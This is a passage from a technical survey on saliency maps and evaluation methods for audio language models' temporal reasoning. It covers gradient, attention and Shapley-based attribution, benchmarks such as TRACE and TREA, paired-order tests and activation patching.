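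The finer spacing makes a map look more precise than it is, because attention layers in the encoder mix information between positions. In Qwen3-Omni, one attention layer can reach across 1 to 8 seconds, and stacked layers can reach further. The model in *Audio Flamingo Next* (2026) processes audio in separate 30-second chunks, so if a dog barks at 29 seconds and an alarm starts at 31, its encoder handles them separately and only the language model can relate them. The method for measuring how much sound one MALiMo cell depends on also works for one encoder position.

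The frequency axis disappears inside the encoder. In Qwen3-Omni, convolutions shrink the spectrogram before the attention layers, leaving one vector per position for all frequencies. That vector can still contain information about pitch, but it has no separate frequency rows to colour on a map. A gradient norm therefore gives one number per position, which is best drawn as a curve under the spectrogram. Stretching it over the spectrogram's full height would wrongly suggest that every frequency mattered equally.

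A curve over time may be enough when sounds follow one another, but it can't show which sound mattered when several overlap. In *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) tested maps for speech recognition by removing the highest-ranked parts of the spectrogram and measuring how quickly transcription errors rose, on a scale where 100 is best. A full time-frequency map scored 91.3, but only 52.9 when reduced to time. Part of that gap may come from removing whole frames instead of small regions, but the frequency detail clearly mattered.

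### Which word to explain

Suppose the question is "what did you hear just before the alarm?" and the model answers "Just before the alarm, a dog was barking." The word to explain is "dog", because the model could have copied "alarm" from the question, and "barking" is easy to predict once "dog" is in the text. The researcher keeps the text before "dog" fixed and differentiates the score for that word.

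As with MALiMo, a margin over a rival is better than a single score, but the rival now has to come from a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which studies errors by language models, uses as the rival the highest-ranked token in the model's top ten that would lead to a more correct answer. If there is none, it searches the top ten of a stronger model from the same family, and if that also fails, it picks a rival by hand. When the answer being explained is correct, the rival should be plausible but wrong. For a question about what came before an alarm, the sound just after the alarm is a natural choice.

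Some names take several tokens, so *The Unheard Alternative* (2025) combines token probabilities into word probabilities before comparing a word with its alternative. The log-probability of "fire engine" is that of "fire" plus that of "engine" given "fire", so its gradient is the sum of the gradients of those two terms.

If a model answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the margin between "B" and another letter is a usable score, but the map may partly reflect how the model handles letters. In *Multi-Domain Audio Question Answering Toward Acoustic Content Reasoning*, Yang, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) ran baseline models for a public challenge. Some replied with an option letter. Another answered the temporal questions in free text without seeing the options, and software then picked the most similar option. Yang and colleagues shuffle the options to test whether accuracy is robust,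 and the same shuffle is a useful control for a map.

### Which layer

A late layer was a sensible place for the map in MALiMo, but it can be the worst place in a language model. The model computes the next token's score from the last layer's vector at the end of the text so far. The last layer's vectors at the audio positions don't affect that score, so their gradients are exactly zero, like those of the image-patch vectors in the last layer of ViT-B/16.

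Primus and Widmer (2026), in *On Temporal Binding in Large Audio Language Models*, traced how information about the order of sounds gets from the audio to the answer. They made pairs of 10-second recordings with the same two sounds in opposite orders and asked whether one sound came before or after the other. They copied the vectors of selected tokens from one recording's run into the other's, one layer at a time. They then measured how far the answer's probability moved towards its value for the recording the vectors came from, where 0 means no effect and 1 means a complete switch.

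Audio Flamingo Next, MOSS-Audio and Qwen3-Omni showed a similar pattern. Swapping the audio positions had a strong effect in early layers and a weaker one in intermediate layers, where swapping only the names of the sounds in the question changed the answer substantially. In layers near the end, the final token had the largest effect of any single token. A gradient map at the audio positions of an intermediate layer would therefore miss the information that had already moved into words such as "dog" and "alarm".

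*Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) found that models differ in how they combine audio and text, so a layer that suits one model may not suit another. The output of the projection module is a safer choice, because when the language model receives audio only as part of its input sequence, the recording can affect the answer only through that output. However, the gradient there is noisier because it passes back through the whole language model.

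### STAG

Cascone and colleagues designed a method called STAG to recover the frequency axis. It produces a time-frequency map for each word in a caption without using gradients:

1. *Time profile.* Take the last layer's vector at each audio position and apply the step that normally turns a vector into vocabulary scores. For the word "dog", the profile a(t) is the score for "dog" at position t, with negative scores set to zero.
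2. *Frequency profile.* Remove one of ten frequency bands from the whole recording and run the model again with the caption held fixed. The profile g(b) is the fall in the probability of "dog" when band b is missing, or zero if the probability rises.
3. *Map.* Multiply the two, so that the value for band b at position t is g(b) × a(t). Smooth the result over time, and scale the maps of all the words in the caption by one shared maximum.

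The product of a time profile and a frequency profile cannot represent every pattern. Suppose an alarm plays a low tone for one second and a high tone for the next, and both matter equally. The time profile is 1 in both seconds and the frequency profile is 1 in both bands, so their product is 1 in all four combinations, including the high band in the first second, where there was no sound. Cascone and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Two overlapping sounds can still get different maps, because each has its own word and so its own frequency profile.

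The time profile is a more serious limitation for questions about order. It uses the last layer's vectors at the audio positions, and those vectors cannot affect the answer, so it shows which moments the model associates with "dog" but not whether the answer depended on them.

The time profile usually can't depend on the question either. *From Attention to Semantics* (Sun, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a general layout in which the audio comes before the question. In a standard language model, each position receives information only from earlier ones, so the time profile for "dog" is the same whether the question is about what came before the alarm or after it. The frequency profile does depend on the question, but it can only strengthen or weaken the map in a frequency band, not move it in time. STAG can locate the dog, which is what captioning requires, but it can't show how the model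 chose the dog over the applause.

Researchers also disagree about how meaningful vocabulary scores at audio positions are. Sun and colleagues found that the scores often produce incoherent or unrelated text. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) found that they produce words for the sounds in a recording, even sounds that the model's caption leaves out, but many of these words were Chinese, such as those for "horse" and "door". STAG looks up only the token in the caption, so it could miss a position where the Chinese word scores highly and the English one does not.

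### How STAG compares with ten other methods

Cascone and colleagues tested the methods on captions from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, using four datasets with known event times. AudioTime has 500 controlled clips with two sounds each, AudioGrounding has 492 real recordings, TACoS has 2,000 and AudioSet-Strong has 14,045. The table gives the average percentage overlap in time between the bright part of a map and the event it should mark.

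| Method | AudioTime | AudioGrounding | TACoS | AudioSet-Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAG | 54.42 | 42.45 | 40.37 | 38.66 |
| TAM | 42.00 | 27.00 | 24.65 | 23.09 |
| Grad-CAM | 33.68 | 29.61 | 30.02 | 31.08 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 20.36 | 26.07 | 29.54 | 27.04 |
| Architectural Surgery | 22.23 | 13.78 | 9.10 | 11.39 |
| Gradient rollout | 17.19 | 9.55 | 5.99 | 6.57 |
| CP-LRP | 6.41 | 4.93 | 2.59 | 4.89 |
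| AttnLRP | 5.52 | 4.40 | 2.61 | 4.41 |
| Attention rollout | 3.32 | 6.17 | 3.41 | 6.78 |
| Raw attention | 1.88 | 2.14 | 1.01 | 2.26 |
| LayerCAM | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

STAG leads by 7.6 to 12.8 points. The next-best method is Grad-CAM on three datasets and TAM, the basis for STAG's time profile, on AudioTime. A second measure tests whether words such as "the" and "of" get little saliency, and STAG also has the best combined score on all four datasets.

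The very low scores need careful interpretation. LayerCAM's profiles were flat, so the automatic threshold marked nothing as bright and the overlap was zero. A map with every position marked as bright would have scored above zero. Overlap also penalises narrow peaks. At 25 positions per second, a three-second bark covers 75 positions, so a map that marks just one position, inside the bark, has an overlap of 1.3%. Raw attention may therefore be in the right place more often than its scores indicate.

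Much of STAG's lead seems to come from smoothing. In a separate comparison of its components on AudioTime, the time-only version scored 40.60. Adding the frequency profile and dropping a step that subtracts other words' maps raised this to 42.52, and replacing a rank-based filter with smoothing over time raised it to 51.93. Applying the same smoothing to Grad-CAM would show how much of the remaining gap is due to STAG's profiles.

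These scores are also weak evidence that the frequency profile is right, since the datasets have no frequency labels. In the final version of STAG, the frequency profile doesn't change the shape of a single word's map over time. It affects the overlap only when several words describe one event, by changing their relative strength.

A deletion test on 1,025 events does use the full map. Removing the region that STAG marked for an event lowered the probability of the words for that event to about 40% of its original value on average. The probability at least halved for 44.6% of events, and 59.5% of events disappeared from a newly generated caption. The probability of words for other events in the same caption fell to about 57% of its original value, so the effect was partly specific to the target event.

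But the removed regions were large, covering an average of 26.0% of the time-frequency plane and containing an average of 37.3% of the sound energy. The main results compare the target with other events, but not with matched random regions.

### Attention weights are a different quantity

An attention layer updates each position with a weighted average of values from other positions. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. A large weight on a position does not mean that the position contributed much to the answer. People may be tempted to plot the weights because the model already computes them and they look like a record of where it "attends".

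Suppose a score is the weighted average of the values at two positions, P and Q. P has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0, and Q has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 10, so the score is 1.

| Quantity | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Gradient with respect to the value | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Gradient with respect to the attention weight | 0 | 10 |
| Attention weight times its gradient | 0 | 1 |

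The whole score comes from Q, although P has nine times the attention weight. The gradient with respect to the values equals the attention weights here because the example has one layer and fixed weights. In a real model, changing the vector at a position also changes the attention weights and everything in later layers, so the gradient and the attention weights can differ widely. In this example, multiplying each weight by the gradient of the score with respect to that weight gives each position's contribution to the score. *Self-Improvement for Audio Large Language Model using Unlabeled Speech* (2025) uses a product of this kind as its saliency score.

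LEAF-X, a method from Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *Listening with Attention*, builds on the same product. It makes a map over time for each word that a speech recogniser transcribes. An attention layer has several heads, each with its own weights, and LEAF-X favours the heads that concentrate on few positions. If a head gives position t the weight aₜ, its entropy is H = −Σ aₜ log aₜ, and with the default setting LEAF-X gives the head an importance of

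1 − H / log T

where T is the number of positions. With four positions, a head that spreads its weight evenly gets 0, one that splits it between two positions gets 0.5, and one that puts it all on one position gets 1. LEAF-X then combines the layers. Optional steps multiply the attention weights by their gradients and give more importance to layers whose removal makes the word less likely.

The table shows results for Whisper-large-v3 on recordings of audiobooks. SaCo also combines attention weights with gradients.

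| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Overlap with the spoken word | Stability under small changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Raw attention | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| SaCo | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| LEAF-X without gradients | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| LEAF-X | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

The abstract gives a 32% improvement in faithfulness, but the deletion score is only 12% better than SaCo's. The 0.06 difference is about as large as the estimated variation between runs, 0.03 to 0.07. The lead was similar on talks transcribed by Canary-Qwen-2.5B, at 0.48 against 0.52. Removing the entropy step worsened the Whisper deletion score most, raising it to 0.57.

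Speech recognition is also a favourable case because each word is spoken at one moment, whereas the evidence for answering "what came before the alarm?" lies in at least two places. LEAF-X also scales each word's map to sum to 1, so even a word the model guessed from the text alone gets a complete map.

The dispute over whether attention explains a model's output began with text models. Jain and Wallace argued in 2019 that it does not, because attention weights often correlated weakly with gradient-based measures and very different weights could leave a prediction almost unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that those alternative weights had been chosen separately for each example, with the rest of the model fixed, while a real model has to learn one way of producing weights for every input. When they trained whole models to use different attention, the alternative weights were less useful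 to a simpler model than the original ones. They also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one.

Papi and colleagues compared attention weights in speech models with maps made by masking parts of the spectrogram. The two agreed moderately, with the best correlations between about 0.5 and 0.6 in most settings. Attention weights correlated more strongly with maps of the encoder's output, so some of the mismatch comes from the encoder mixing information between positions. Papi and colleagues describe attention as capturing about half of what matters, but a correlation of 0.5 doesn't measure the share that attention captures.

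Sun and colleagues found that when Audio Flamingo 3 described everyday sounds in 495 clips, it gave the audio similar total attention whether the sound it named was real or invented. In one clip, it reported a bleating goat that wasn't there. Silencing the ten positions that got the most attention for the goat removed both the goat and the real sound of water from its new description.

Attention still affects answers about time. *A Closer Look at Failure Modes in Temporal Understanding* changed how two models distributed attention over the audio and corrected about 20% of their wrong answers. Increasing the total attention to audio corrected at most 16% for one model and 10% for the other. These figures count only questions the models originally got wrong, and with four options, randomly changing the answers would also correct some of them. When the redistribution covered every layer, accuracy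 over all questions fell in five of six tests.

### What each method costs

The table shows roughly how many model runs it takes to explain one word, counting the run on the intact recording. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass.

| Method | Runs | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 1 forward | Inside of the model |
| Gradient norm | 1 forward, 1 backward | Inside of the model |
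| LEAF-X, all steps | 1 forward, 1 backward, up to 1 more forward per layer | Inside of the model |
| STAG | 11 forward, which cover every word in the caption | Inside of the model |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 forward, 50 backward | Inside of the model |
| Occlusion, 8 events | 9 forward | Word probabilities |
| Exact Shapley values, 8 events | 256 forward | Word probabilities |
| Sampled Shapley values, 505 slices of sound, 100 random orders | About 50,000 forward | Word probabilities |

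Papi and colleagues' masking method used 20,000 altered versions of each input. For their smallest model, making the maps took about 27 hours, while transcribing the speech took about 2.5 minutes. For the largest, making the maps took six to eight days.

A gradient map is a reasonable first choice when the weights are available and nobody knows where the relevant sounds are. One backward pass covers all 505 positions, and the peaks suggest which stretches to remove in a follow-up test. The method also suits surveys of thousands of clips. It needs more memory than generating an answer, because the software must store each layer's values for the backward pass.

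Gradient maps mostly lose their computational advantage when the events are known. Removing eight events one at a time takes about three times the computation of a gradient map, and it tests the effect of each sound directly. It also works with a commercial model that returns only its output, although without word probabilities the researcher has to compare the answers instead.

Shapley values are worth the extra runs when one sound can substitute for another. A sound's Shapley value is the change in the score when that sound is added, averaged over all possible orders of adding the sounds. Suppose a fire engine passes twice, and the score is 1 if at least one pass is present and 0 otherwise. Removing either pass alone leaves the score at 1, so occlusion gives each pass a value of 0, whereas each has a Shapley value of 0.5.

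The same calculation can use encoded positions instead of whole sounds. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026) gives every audio position a Shapley value for each generated token. *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music* (2025) adds up the absolute values separately for audio and text to estimate how much each contributes to an answer. If the audio's share is close to zero, a map over time can explain little of the answer, even if its peaks look clear.

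## Testing whether the model reasons about order

In the 2019 figure, the map for the fire-truck question is brightest just before the alarm, and the network correctly answers "no". A network that works out the order of the sounds could produce this map, but so could several networks that don't. Telling them apart requires experiments that test the answers as well as the map.

### Other explanations of the fire-truck map

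The score may be sensitive only to the alarm and the audio around it. The question names the alarm, so it probably amplifies the network's alarm detectors. The receptive field is wide enough that cells centred before the alarm can respond to it. The map would then be bright in the right place even if the network never identified the sound there.

The network might also react to anything that sounds like a fire truck, wherever it occurs in the recording. If a car passes just before the alarm and the network misidentifies it as a fire truck, that segment of the saliency map could be bright for any question about fire trucks, including one that doesn't mention an alarm.

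Alternatively, the network may have memorised pairs of sounds. Fayek and Johnson ensured that no test clip repeats the exact sequence of a training clip, but shorter stretches can repeat. Their 400 recordings can form 160,000 ordered pairs. If every clip length from 5 to 12 events is equally common, the 80,000 training clips contain about 600,000 pairs of neighbouring sounds, an average of nearly four examples of each possible pair. The network could therefore learn "fire engine running into alarm" as one compound sound and detect it as it would a single bark.

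The network could also work out the order before the mapped layer, either in earlier convolutions or in the controller that processes the recording. Fayek and Johnson call this controller "crucial" for temporal reasoning, and a late-layer gradient leaves out its influence. The network would still be reasoning about order, but the bright cells would show only where the last few layers use the result.

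| What the network does | Experiment | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to the alarm and its surroundings | Put a fire truck in place of the sound before the alarm | Answer stays "no" |
| Reacts to a fire truck anywhere | Move that fire truck to after the alarm | Answer stays "yes" |
| Has memorised neighbouring pairs | Keep some pairs out of the training clips, then test on them | Accuracy falls on those pairs |
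| Works out the order in the controller | Copy the controller's output from a clip with the order reversed | Answer switches |

### Which map would have counted against reasoning?

Perez and colleagues mapped where FiLM's pooled features came from, and took both patterns they found as signs of reasoning. When the features came only from the object that the answer referred to, they concluded that the network had found that object before the classifier began. When the features also came from other objects in the question, they concluded that the classifier does some of the reasoning.

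Either reading may be right, but if both are allowed, few maps would have counted as evidence against reasoning. A map showing that the model used features from irrelevant objects might have. But Perez and colleagues' own experiment with 1×1 convolutions suggests that one location can hold information about its neighbours, so even a map that highlighted the wrong place would have been compatible with reasoning.

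The fire-truck map has the same problem, because very different patterns could all be explained as reasoning about order. A bright patch on the alarm could mean the network was locating the alarm, and one on a fire truck elsewhere in the clip could mean it was ruling out that truck. If the whole clip were bright, the network could have been checking every sound. To avoid this problem, a researcher can write down which patterns would count as failures before computing any maps.

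Perez and colleagues do mention an example where the network answers incorrectly and its features come from less accurate locations, which could have turned out otherwise. If maps reflect reasoning, they should generally be worse when the answer is wrong. One example can't establish this pattern, but a large benchmark can test for it, and TRACE, described below, did so for sound.

### How much one map should change a reader's mind

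Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a network does or doesn't reason about order. A well-placed map has a probability of 0.8 if the network reasons and 0.6 if it doesn't, since many shortcuts also make the right segment bright. After seeing such a map, the reader's belief that the network reasons should be

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.57

These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for MALiMo. With the same figures, other evidence would change the 50% as follows:

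| Evidence | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|
| One well-placed map from a random clip | 57% |
| One badly placed map from a random clip | 33% |
| The best map from five clips, if it is well placed | 50.2% |
| 16 well-placed maps from 20 random clips | 86% |

The best of five maps provides almost no evidence of reasoning, because at least one will be well placed 99% of the time even if the network doesn't reason. Maps from twenty random clips are much more convincing, but only because the example assumes that a reasoning network produces well-placed maps more often. If a shortcut produces them just as often, more maps won't help distinguish it from reasoning.

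The best argument for making maps, also shown in the table, is that a badly placed map lowers belief by 17 points, while a well-placed one raises it by only 7. Because a late layer has a wide receptive field, a misplaced patch should lower belief by less than 17 points, but maps from many clips can still show that a model relies on the wrong sounds.

Researchers can also use maps to choose what to test next. In one TRACE scene, a clock and a camera both click. Morais and colleagues found that the clock had a high value in some models' maps, especially when the answer was wrong. The models may have confused the two clicks, and replacing the clock with a less similar sound would test this.

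### Does the model need the recording?

A saliency map means little if the model would give the same answers without the recording. On DAQA, a network that receives only the question reaches 44.5% accuracy. Fayek and Johnson also trained networks on the audio alone, one for each question template. These scored 43.59%, compared with 39.72% for always giving a template's most common answer, so the audio alone also helps a little in predicting the answer.

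For an audio language model, the equivalent test is to replace the recording with silence or noise. Morais and colleagues cite earlier benchmarks where substituting random noise hardly changed some models' scores. *A Closer Look at Failure Modes in Temporal Understanding* replaced the recordings with silence for its questions about which of four sounds starts first, ends last or lasts longest. The four models scored between 21% and 33%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

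Qwen2-Audio scored exactly the same with silence as with the real recordings, at 30.87%, 28.06% and 32.54% on the three tasks. Adding the audio to a written caption didn't change its scores either. The model may have ignored the audio, or a software fault may have kept the audio from reaching it. A fault seems more likely, because Qwen2-Audio did much better than guessing on order questions in another benchmark. In either case, a saliency map of its answers would have shown nothing about how it uses sound.

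Beating the silence baseline doesn't show that a model tracks time, either. When a clip had too few sounds to fill the benchmark's four options, the remaining options were sounds from other categories. If a clip has only two labelled sounds, a model that recognises both can rule out the other options and be right half the time without knowing which came first.

On the question of which sound starts first, Audio Flamingo 3 scored 71.59% with only a general caption and 60.42% with only the audio. This may be partly because a caption reveals which sounds are present, and perhaps also their order if the writer listed them as they occurred.

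### Scores for order alone

Overall accuracy on "temporal" questions often combines results for order, duration and counting. *Benchmarking and Confidence Evaluation of LALMs For Temporal Reasoning* (Bhattacharya, Kulkarni and Ganapathy, 2025) tests these skills separately in a benchmark called TREA, with 200 multiple-choice questions on each. A typical order question asks which sound came after a can opening. No sound occurs twice in the clips used for order questions. The table shows accuracy in percent.

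| | Order | Duration | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9 | 92.2 | 81.1 |
| Guessing | 23.5 | 27.5 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 61.0 | 38.5 | 31.0 |
| SALMONN | 34.0 | 42.0 | 20.5 |
| SALMONN's description, with Llama 3.3 answering | 69.0 | 47.0 | 45.5 |

The human scores come from six people who answered 15 questions of each kind, so 98.9% corresponds to a single mistake in 90 answers.

In the last row, SALMONN described the recording in words, and a text-only model, Llama 3.3, answered the question from that description. This doubled accuracy on order, so SALMONN's descriptions often contained information that it failed to use when it answered the question itself. Part of the gain could also come from Llama 3.3, a much larger model, being better at multiple-choice questions.

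Bhattacharya and colleagues also tested consistency by making 60 variations of each of 15 order questions. They reworded the question or changed the recording, for example by inserting silence between sounds, while keeping the right answer the same. Qwen2-Audio changed its answer in 23.0% of these cases and SALMONN in 33.2%. Consistency doesn't guarantee understanding. SALMONN changed only 7.0% of its answers to the equivalent counting questions, but only 17.3% of its answers were right.

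Newer models also handle some temporal questions better than others. *Augmenting Large Audio-Language Models with Frame-Level Grounding for Fine-Grained Temporal Perception* (2026) tested Qwen3-Omni on a question set from a 2025 public challenge. The set uses 10-second clips and covers 26 classes of sound (*Multi-Domain Audio Question Answering Benchmark Toward Acoustic Content Reasoning*, 2025). Qwen3-Omni scored 57.80% alone and 71.26% with a tool that found when each sound started and ended. The tool added 32.08 points on duration but only a modest amount on order, where the model was already fairly strong. The overall score of 57.80% is therefore a poor measure of how well the model handles order.

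A model could score well on order by memorising pairs, and testing it on new combinations can check for this. Perez and colleagues trained FiLM on images in which cubes had one set of colours and cylinders another, then tested it with the colours exchanged. Accuracy fell from 98.3% to 75.6%. They concluded that the network had partly memorised combinations, for example that cubes are not cyan. Further training on the exchanged colours raised accuracy on them to 96.9% but lowered accuracy on the original combinations to 80.8%.

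For DAQA, a researcher could remove every training clip in which a fire engine comes directly before an alarm, keep those with the opposite order, and test on clips with the missing order. The researcher would also have to remove training questions about the missing order, because otherwise the network would learn that their answer is always "no". Fayek and Johnson report no test of this kind.

### The paired-order test

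A model can answer a question about order correctly but give a wrong reason. Sridhar and colleagues describe a model that correctly answered that whispering began after a drum kit. It added that the whispering started at 10.2 seconds, but it had received only 10 seconds of audio.

The paired-order test makes it harder to score well by guessing. The model answers the same question about two recordings that contain the same sounds in different orders, and the pair counts as correct only if both answers are right. For example, the question might be "Was there a fire truck just before the alarm?" The right answer is "yes" for a recording of a fire truck, then an alarm, then a car, and "no" for a recording of a car, then an alarm, then a fire truck.

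Suppose a model answers 100 such pairs:

| Result | Pairs | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55 | 110 |
| One right | 40 | 40 |
| Neither right | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 150 of 200 |

Accuracy on individual recordings is 75%, but pair accuracy is only 55%. A model that ignores order gives the same answer to both recordings in a pair, so it gets exactly one right. Its ordinary accuracy is therefore 50% and its pair accuracy is 0%. Random guessing would get 25% of pairs right.

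The full counts are worth reporting because they suggest how a model fails. These results would fit a model that tracks the order in 50 pairs, ignores it in 30 and guesses in 20. On average, the guesses would add 5 pairs with both answers right, 10 with one right and 5 with neither. Other mixtures could give the same counts. Many pairs with neither answer right would suggest that the model confuses "before" with "after".

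The recordings should rule out shortcuts. If the alarm were always in the middle of the clip, a network could pass by checking the first half whenever the question contains "before". Putting all three sounds in the second half prevents this, because neither recording then has a fire truck in the first half. The fire truck and the car should have the same length and similar loudness, so that swapping them doesn't move the alarm or make one position unusually loud. A network that has memorised pairs could still pass, so some of the tested combinations should be left out of training.

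*CompA* (Ghosh, Seth and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version of this test for models that match recordings with captions. Its CompA-order benchmark has 400 sets of recordings. The recordings in a set contain the same two sounds in different orders, and 100 of the sets include a third recording with both sounds at once. A model has to choose the right caption for every recording and the right recording for every caption. Ghosh and colleagues score whole sets because scoring the recordings in a set separately tends to overestimate a model's ability.

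*AQAScore* (Kuan, Chang and Lee, 2026) tested newer audio language models on the same benchmark. It asked each model whether a recording contained the events in a caption and used the probability of "yes" as the match score. The table shows the percentage of sets in which the model got every choice right.

| | Choosing captions | Choosing recordings | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.60 | 91.20 | 87.40 |
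| Guessing | 19.70 | 19.70 | 16.67 |
| CLAP, a standard matching model | 22.80 | 8.35 | 4.70 |
| CompA-CLAP, trained to distinguish orders | 40.70 | 35.60 | 33.85 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 51.00 | 42.50 | 32.25 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 67.00 | 52.00 | 45.75 |

CLAP scores below chance at choosing recordings and on the combined score, as a model that ignores order would. Such a model prefers the same recording for both captions, so it always gets one wrong, whereas random guessing sometimes gets both right.

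Qwen2.5-Omni-7B does far better but still scores well below people. The wording of the question may lower its score. Both captions describe events in the recording, so if the question is taken literally, a model could reasonably answer "yes" to each. Asking directly about order would be a fairer test.

### TRACE: maps, answers and changes of order

TRACE, the benchmark by Morais and colleagues, combines saliency maps with tests of this kind. It has 1,000 original scenes, each 10 seconds long, with up to three short sounds over steady noise. Each of these scenes has four yes-or-no questions: two about whether a sound is present, one about order and one about counting. TRACE also has 3,000 altered scenes with one question each, for 7,000 items in total.

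Some alterations, such as a new background or a change in loudness, leave the right answer the same, while others are meant to change it. Morais and colleagues removed a sound in 257 scenes, reversed the order in 234 and changed the number of repetitions in 207.

The maps show an estimated Shapley value for each of the 20 half-second windows in a recording. The estimates come from silencing windows in random orders and measuring the change in the margin between "yes" and "no". Because the maps measure the effect of removing sound, they are better evidence of which sounds the model uses than a gradient norm is.

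The table gives accuracy on the original scenes and the share of maps with a density ratio above 1, meaning that they put more saliency on the target sounds than the sounds' duration predicts. All values are percentages.

| Model | Order | Existence | Counting | Target highlighted, all questions | Target highlighted, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo Next | 31.2 | 73.5 | 42.0 | 73.1 | 71.2 |
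| Audio Flamingo 3 | 52.1 | 69.8 | 60.3 | 71.6 | 66.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 63.5 | 74.5 | 58.5 | 73.1 | 72.2 |
| Kimi-Audio | 70.9 | 69.3 | 67.9 | 69.1 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 73.3 | 73.6 | 92.9 | 72.4 | 72.5 |
| All five | 58.2 | 72.3 | 64.3 | | |

Order is the hardest task overall, and the results are weaker than they look. Morais and colleagues compare them with the 50% expected from guessing, but the answer to about 68% of all order questions in TRACE is "no". If that share is similar for the original scenes, a model that always answered "no" would beat three of the five models, and one that always answered "yes" would score close to Audio Flamingo Next's 31.2%.

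The main finding is that, for every model, the map highlighted the target in about two-thirds or more of the wrong answers. Morais and colleagues conclude that the models usually locate the relevant sound but fail to interpret it.

The last two columns show that the maps highlight the target almost as often when the model's answer is wrong as they do overall, with a largest difference of 5 points. This suggests that a map highlighting the right sounds is little evidence that the model answered correctly.

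A density ratio above 1 is a low threshold, since many random maps would also exceed it. Individual maps are also noisy, because each is computed from fewer than five complete random orders. Morais and colleagues therefore draw conclusions only from averages over thousands of items. On average, the target receives 9 to 15 percentage points more of the saliency than its duration predicts, so the models respond to the right sounds more than chance would explain.

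The maps also do not explain why some models are more accurate than others. The average share of saliency on the target ranges only from 0.26 to 0.31, while overall accuracy ranges from 55.0% to 78.4%.

Some evidence within each model favours the maps. In a statistical model that allows for differences between scenes, an increase of 0.1 in the target's share of saliency multiplied the odds of a correct answer by between 1.06 and 1.34. But for Audio Flamingo Next and Qwen3-Omni, the average share was higher on wrong answers than on right ones. Morais and colleagues don't reconcile these results, so even this modest association is uncertain.

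The direction of the effect matters as well as its location. On order questions with the answer "yes", the target sounds' net effect towards "yes" was +0.166 when the model was right and −0.026 when it was wrong. Part of this difference follows from the method, because Shapley values add up to a change in the margin and a model that answers "no" has a negative margin. But a gradient norm has no sign, so it can be equally large whether a sound pushes the model towards the right answer or the wrong one.

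The altered scenes provide the strongest evidence about reasoning. When the right answer changed, Qwen3-Omni changed its answer in 45.9% of cases and Audio Flamingo Next in 22.8%. These figures pool scenes with reversed order and scenes with removed or repeated sounds. The models also changed their answers in 9.3% to 20.1% of cases where the right answer stayed the same.

These rates also limit pair accuracy. If the right answer to a yes-or-no question changes and the model's answer doesn't, one of its two answers must be wrong. Qwen3-Omni could therefore answer both questions correctly in at most 45.9% of these pairs, even though it answers 78.4% of the original questions correctly.

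### Intervening inside the model

Probing and activation patching can help find where a model works out the order, which none of these tests shows. *Probing* trains a small predictor to recover a fact, such as when a dog barked, from the model's internal values. This shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it. *Activation patching* tests whether the model uses its internal values by copying them from a run on one recording into a run on another and measuring how the answer changes.

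Primus and Widmer used patching to trace information about order into the names of the sounds, and measured the effect as

S = (p₁ − p) / (p₁ − p₂)

where p₁ is the probability of the original answer for the first recording, p₂ is its probability for the recording with the order reversed, and p is its probability after patching. If these are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.3, then S = 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, so patching produces three-quarters of the effect of reversing the whole recording.

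Probes trained on the model's internal values for a sound's name also predicted roughly when that sound occurred in a 30-second recording. At the best layers, the average error was about 3.5 to 4 seconds, even for types of sound absent from their training data. Always guessing the middle of the recording would give an error of around 7 seconds if sounds were equally likely to occur anywhere. Predictions were worse for a sound that the question didn't mention, which suggests that the model represents roughly when the sound it is asked about occurred.

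To test whether the model uses this rough timing information, Primus and Widmer averaged its internal values for sounds at different positions, after removing differences between types of sound. The averages formed a curved path from early to late. They then shifted the values for a sound's name along this path and asked the model whether that sound came before or after another.

In real recordings, pushing towards "late" made "after" more likely, and pushing towards "early" made "before" more likely. Pushing against the original answer flipped it in 82% of cases for Audio Flamingo Next, 84.2% for MOSS-Audio and 70.7% for Qwen3-Omni. Pushing towards the original answer left it unchanged in 99.5% of cases. A push that merely disrupted the model would probably have changed more of those answers.

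This is much stronger evidence about order than a saliency map, but the model could still be using a shortcut. If it answered "after" whenever the first-named sound came late in the recording, it would respond to the push in the same way without comparing the two sounds. Pushing the other sound instead would test for this shortcut, because a model that compares the sounds should then change its answer in the opposite direction. Primus and Widmer describe pushing only the sound that the question asks about.

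The same pushes didn't reliably change the start times the models gave. Primus and Widmer conclude that models use separate mechanisms for rough order and exact timing. A saliency map for "when did the dog bark?" may therefore reveal little about how the same model answers "did the dog bark before the alarm?"

A model can also track time roughly and still answer poorly. Audio Flamingo Next responded strongly to the pushes but had the lowest accuracy on order in TRACE. When asked for exact start times, it answered "0 seconds" in 56.1% of cases.

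Changing a model's attention has had smaller effects. *A Closer Look at Failure Modes in Temporal Understanding* sharpened or smoothed attention over the audio in one layer of each of two models, raising average accuracy from 55.9% to 59.1%. The paper doesn't mention choosing the layer on a separate set of questions, so some of this gain may come from picking the layer that happened to do best.

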